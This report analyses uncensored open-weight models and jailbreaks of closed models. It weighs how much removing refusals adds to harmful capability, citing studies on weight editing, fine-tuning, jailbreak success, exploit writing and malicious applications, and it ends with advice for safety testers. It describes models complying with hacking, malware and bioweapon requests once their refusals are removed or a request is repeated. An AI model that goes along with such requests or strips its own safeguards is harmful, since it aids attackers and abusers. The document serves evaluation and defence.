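The uncensored models that most people run are also smaller than the leading open models. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* reports that 41% of the entries it found have 3 to 8 billion parameters, a size that suits laptops and home graphics cards. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models able to run on consumer hardware match the best models within a year. Someone with a home computer may therefore be about a year behind the leading closed models, rather than four months, and further behind if removing refusals damaged the model.

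Whether jailbreaking a closed model is worthwhile depends on the task. Suppose a jailbreak gets a closed model to answer 60% of harmful requests but lowers its answer quality from 0.90 to 0.81. Its expected usefulness is 0.6 × 0.81, or about 0.49. An uncensored open model that answers 94% of requests with a quality of 0.75 has an expected usefulness of about 0.71, so it is the better choice on average. But if the open model can't do a task, its answer quality is zero, and the jailbroken closed model is more useful even if it rarely complies.

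The 2024 view is therefore still right about where jailbreak prompts can add most, but it now applies to fewer tasks. The prompts matter mainly for tasks that closed models can do and open models can't yet. If open models stay about as far behind closed ones as they are now, they will be able to do many of those tasks in less than a year.

Closed models have other drawbacks for a criminal. Their developers can monitor use, ban accounts and fix the weakness behind a jailbreak, while nobody can monitor a model on a private computer. Open models can also be cheaper. AISI estimated that a long run on its simulated networks cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. Still, 71% of the 52 websites that Lin and colleagues found running on uncensored models also offered safety-trained or closed ones.

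For some harmful tasks, a user needs neither a jailbreak nor an uncensored model. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, but it never refused when CAISI asked it to develop working exploits for known software flaws. AISI also found that refusals barely hindered its tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused, but it complied after AISI repeated the request a few times.

Where GLM-5.2 did refuse, jailbreaks helped little. CAISI tried 30 public jailbreaks on its malicious hacking requests and selected the most effective one for each model. Even the one selected for GLM-5.2 tended to reduce the relevant detail in its responses. CAISI measured detail by counting relevant keywords, so additional refusals could explain part of the drop. It did not test an uncensored version of the model.

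### When ability becomes the limit

Once a model has stopped refusing, a jailbreak can't give it knowledge or skill that it lacks. In *Willing but Unable*, Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026) separated refusal from ability in three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model for writing software. They asked each model to rewrite 70 secure programs with a specified, well-known security flaw, to produce examples for training software that detects such flaws. They ran every request three times on the original models and on versions edited to remove refusals, for a total of 1,260 responses.

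Three automatic detectors checked the rewritten programs, and two of the researchers reviewed every program that at least one detector flagged. Each cell below lists the figure for 20 longer web applications first, then the figure for 50 shorter programs.

| Model size | Refusals before editing | Success before editing | Success after editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 0% / 6.7% | 31.7% / 50.0% | 25.0% / 48.0% |
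| 7 billion | 73.3% / 4.7% | 21.7% / 94.0% | 90.0% / 89.3% |
| 14 billion | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 88.3% / 96.7% |

After editing, none of the models refused more than 2% of requests. The 14B model refused every request before editing and completed nearly all of them afterward, so it already had the ability. The 3B model had rarely refused even before editing, and editing didn't improve its results. It often copied the secure program and only added a comment, or changed the wrong part. A clearer request might fix some of these failures, but they aren't refusals, which are what jailbreak prompts are designed to overcome.

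The small difference between the 7B and 14B models suggests that the task was easy for both, and a harder task could reveal a larger gap. The study also covers only one family of models and one type of flaw, and planting a flaw in a program differs from attacking someone's computer. The study shows that ability limits what an uncensored model can do, but it doesn't measure uplift.

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, studied a wider range of sizes at the research organisation FAR.AI. They took five of Meta's Llama 3 models, from 1 to 405 billion parameters, and estimated what they call effective dangerous capabilities:

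compliance with dangerous requests × accuracy on related harmless questions

This measure is close to willingness times answer quality, except that the two factors come from different sets of questions. For biology, compliance is measured on 283 open-ended requests about biological weapons, and accuracy on the multiple-choice WMDP test. The "safety gap" is the change in this product when someone removes the model's refusals.

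Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of the requests, while some of the altered ones complied with up to 95%. Removing refusals hardly changed accuracy, which rose with model size from about 55% for the smallest model to 85% for the largest. The safety gap therefore grew with size. The original models' results stayed low and roughly constant, except for the 70B model, which complied more often. Someone who tested only the original models could easily have missed how much more accurate the large ones were.

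The product of compliance and accuracy probably understates how much size matters. Random guessing gets 25% on a four-option test, so a model that complied with 95% of requests but answered at random would still score about 0.24. The largest Llama's accuracy was 60 points above chance, twice the smallest's 30-point margin.

Other weaknesses could make the estimate too high. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that a model may be worse at answering dangerous questions than harmless ones, and nobody checked the dangerous answers for accuracy. They also measured compliance with a StrongREJECT judge, which can record a useless answer as a refusal, so a weak model's lack of ability may count against it twice.

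### Compared with a web search

There is a good case that an uncensored model adds little to what people can already find. Souly and colleagues chose questions that a person could answer online within an hour, so even a perfect score would show only that a model can save someone up to an hour of searching.

A search engine could even be more useful than a small model. Small models contain less information than the web, and they sometimes produce false details that a beginner can't recognize. A person following wrong instructions may do worse than one who found a reliable source. Many crimes also require more than information, such as materials, money or practical skill, and text does little to supply the first two.

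This case is strongest for short factual questions and much weaker for tasks in which the model does the work itself. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The developers had published the fixes but not yet delivered them to users. A web search could have found the fixes but would not have written the attacks. The tests on simulated networks also measure work that a search engine cannot do.

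These results are harder to interpret for biology. The largest Llama's score of 85% on a multiple-choice test shows broad knowledge, but not that the model could guide a beginner through laboratory work. Testing that would require comparing people who have the model's help with people who don't.

In a controlled study of uplift, researchers would randomly assign people with similar skills to groups and give them all the same safe task that resembles part of a harmful one. Everyone would have web search. One group would also get an uncensored model, and another would get a stronger model without refusals. The researchers would then compare how many people in each group succeeded and how long they took.

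Such a study has to be large to detect modest effects. In the invented figures above, an uncensored model raises the chance of success from 20% to 26%. Researchers would need about 770 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a rise from 20% to 40% would take only about 80 per group. A small study that finds no uplift may therefore have missed a moderate effect.

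Measuring what a jailbreak adds to an uncensored model would be even harder. Detecting the drop from 26% to 24% in the example would take more than 7,000 people per group. Tests on models alone would cost far less, but they can't show how a person would use the answers.

### How many there are, and who uses them

Researchers have found thousands of uncensored models on Hugging Face, many of them copies.

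| | Lin and colleagues | *Uncensored Open-weight Models* |
|---|---|---|
| Data collected up to | July 2025 | March 2026 |
| Total found | 11,598 models | 12,360 repositories |
| Compressed copies | 8,647 | 8,164 |
| Applications found on GitHub | 229 | 1,643 |
| Applications classed as malicious | 14 (6%) | 411 (25%) |

A repository is a page that holds a model's files or a dataset. Besides the copies, the 2026 total includes 3,471 original uncensored models, 547 merged models and 178 datasets. The two totals are similar, but the difference between them doesn't measure growth, because Lin and colleagues included base models that nobody had altered, while the later study counted only repositories connected with removing refusals, starting in January 2024.

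The 2026 study has better evidence of growth. People published about 89 original uncensored models a month in the 22 months before a new tool automated much of the work, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. Many of these are likely slight variations on the same few models, so the range of harmful tasks that uncensored models can do has probably grown much more slowly.

Download figures don't measure harm any better either. The most downloaded model on Lin and colleagues' list, with almost 20 million downloads, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, an ordinary base model that people use for many purposes. Mistral AI itself released the top three, which account for almost a quarter of all downloads on the list. One person may also download a model many times, and someone who downloads it once can use it indefinitely or share it without adding to the count.

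Applications are closer to actual use, but the share classed as malicious was 6% in the 2025 study and 25% in the 2026 study. Two security professionals reviewed the 229 applications in the 2025 study by hand. All 14 that they called malicious offered "not safe for work" role-play or storytelling, including one that imitates Hitler. In the 2026 study, GPT-5 classified the applications and nobody checked its labels. That study's malicious category covered hacking, fraud, malware and content that exploits the lack of safeguards. The difference may therefore come more from the definitions and the classifier than from any change in behaviour.

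Some of the applications are plainly meant for crime. The 2026 study found nine repositories for generating malware. It also found that one GitHub user had built two hacking tools on Dolphin 2.6 Mixtral, the model used in the StrongREJECT experiments. The more popular tool had 201 stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes, which show interest but not whether anyone used it successfully.

Lin and colleagues also searched three underground forums. Of the 16,106 listings they collected, 32 were about uncensored models. Most of these advertised applications for erotic role-play, malicious code or hacking. In the rest, experienced users explained how to run such models privately. The listings are good evidence that criminals discuss and sell uncensored models, but they don't show how many attacks the models made possible or whether the buyers could have managed without them.

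The most common service on the 52 websites was "not safe for work" role-play, often erotic, which 37 of them offered, while ten offered hacking and malicious code. One role-play service had more than 14,000 active users, and Lin and colleagues cite reports that it hosted prompts associated with child sexual abuse. Web search is a poor baseline for judging this kind of harm, because the harm lies in the text the model writes. A fairly weak model can write such text, so the limited ability that holds back a would-be hacker offers little protection here.

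### What testers should do

Testers should examine an open model with its refusals removed, since anyone who downloads it can remove them. Dombrowski and colleagues say that testing an open model with its refusals intact is misleading. CAISI calls its results for GLM-5.2 a lower bound, because it used only prompts and people can also remove the model's refusals.

In a mid-2025 review of public documents, Dombrowski and colleagues found no sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had assessed their open models after removing refusals. Meta said it had assessed chemical, biological and nuclear risks but did not publish its methods or results. OpenAI did test a helpful-only version of gpt-oss that year.

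How a tester removes refusals can also affect the result. On harmless trivia questions, fine-tuning typically lowered the quality of the Llama models' answers by 10 to 30 percentage points, while weight editing made little difference. But weight editing leaves many refusals in some models. A tester who uses only one method may mistake damage or remaining refusals for a lack of ability, so it is safer to try several methods and report the strongest result.

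Tests of jailbreaks on closed models need a similar comparison. If a developer measures only the jailbroken answers, a low score could mean that the model lacks the knowledge or that the jailbreak prompts made its answers worse. The developer can tell which by asking a helpful-only version the plain question. Developers also shouldn't rely on jailbreaks to weaken a model, since Zhu and colleagues found very small losses in the most capable model they tested. A user of an uncensored model can avoid the loss altogether by leaving out the jailbreak.

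For open models, most of this testing has to happen before release. AISI points out that private hosting, low cost and safety research are real benefits of open models, but that a developer can't withdraw a model after people have copied it. Hugging Face no longer hosts the account that was the second-largest source of compressed uncensored models, yet *Uncensored Open-weight Models* reports that copies of that account's models still circulate. Government reviews may not provide the needed pre-release testing. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the White House's voluntary reviews of cyber risk cover certain closed models but reportedly no open ones so far.
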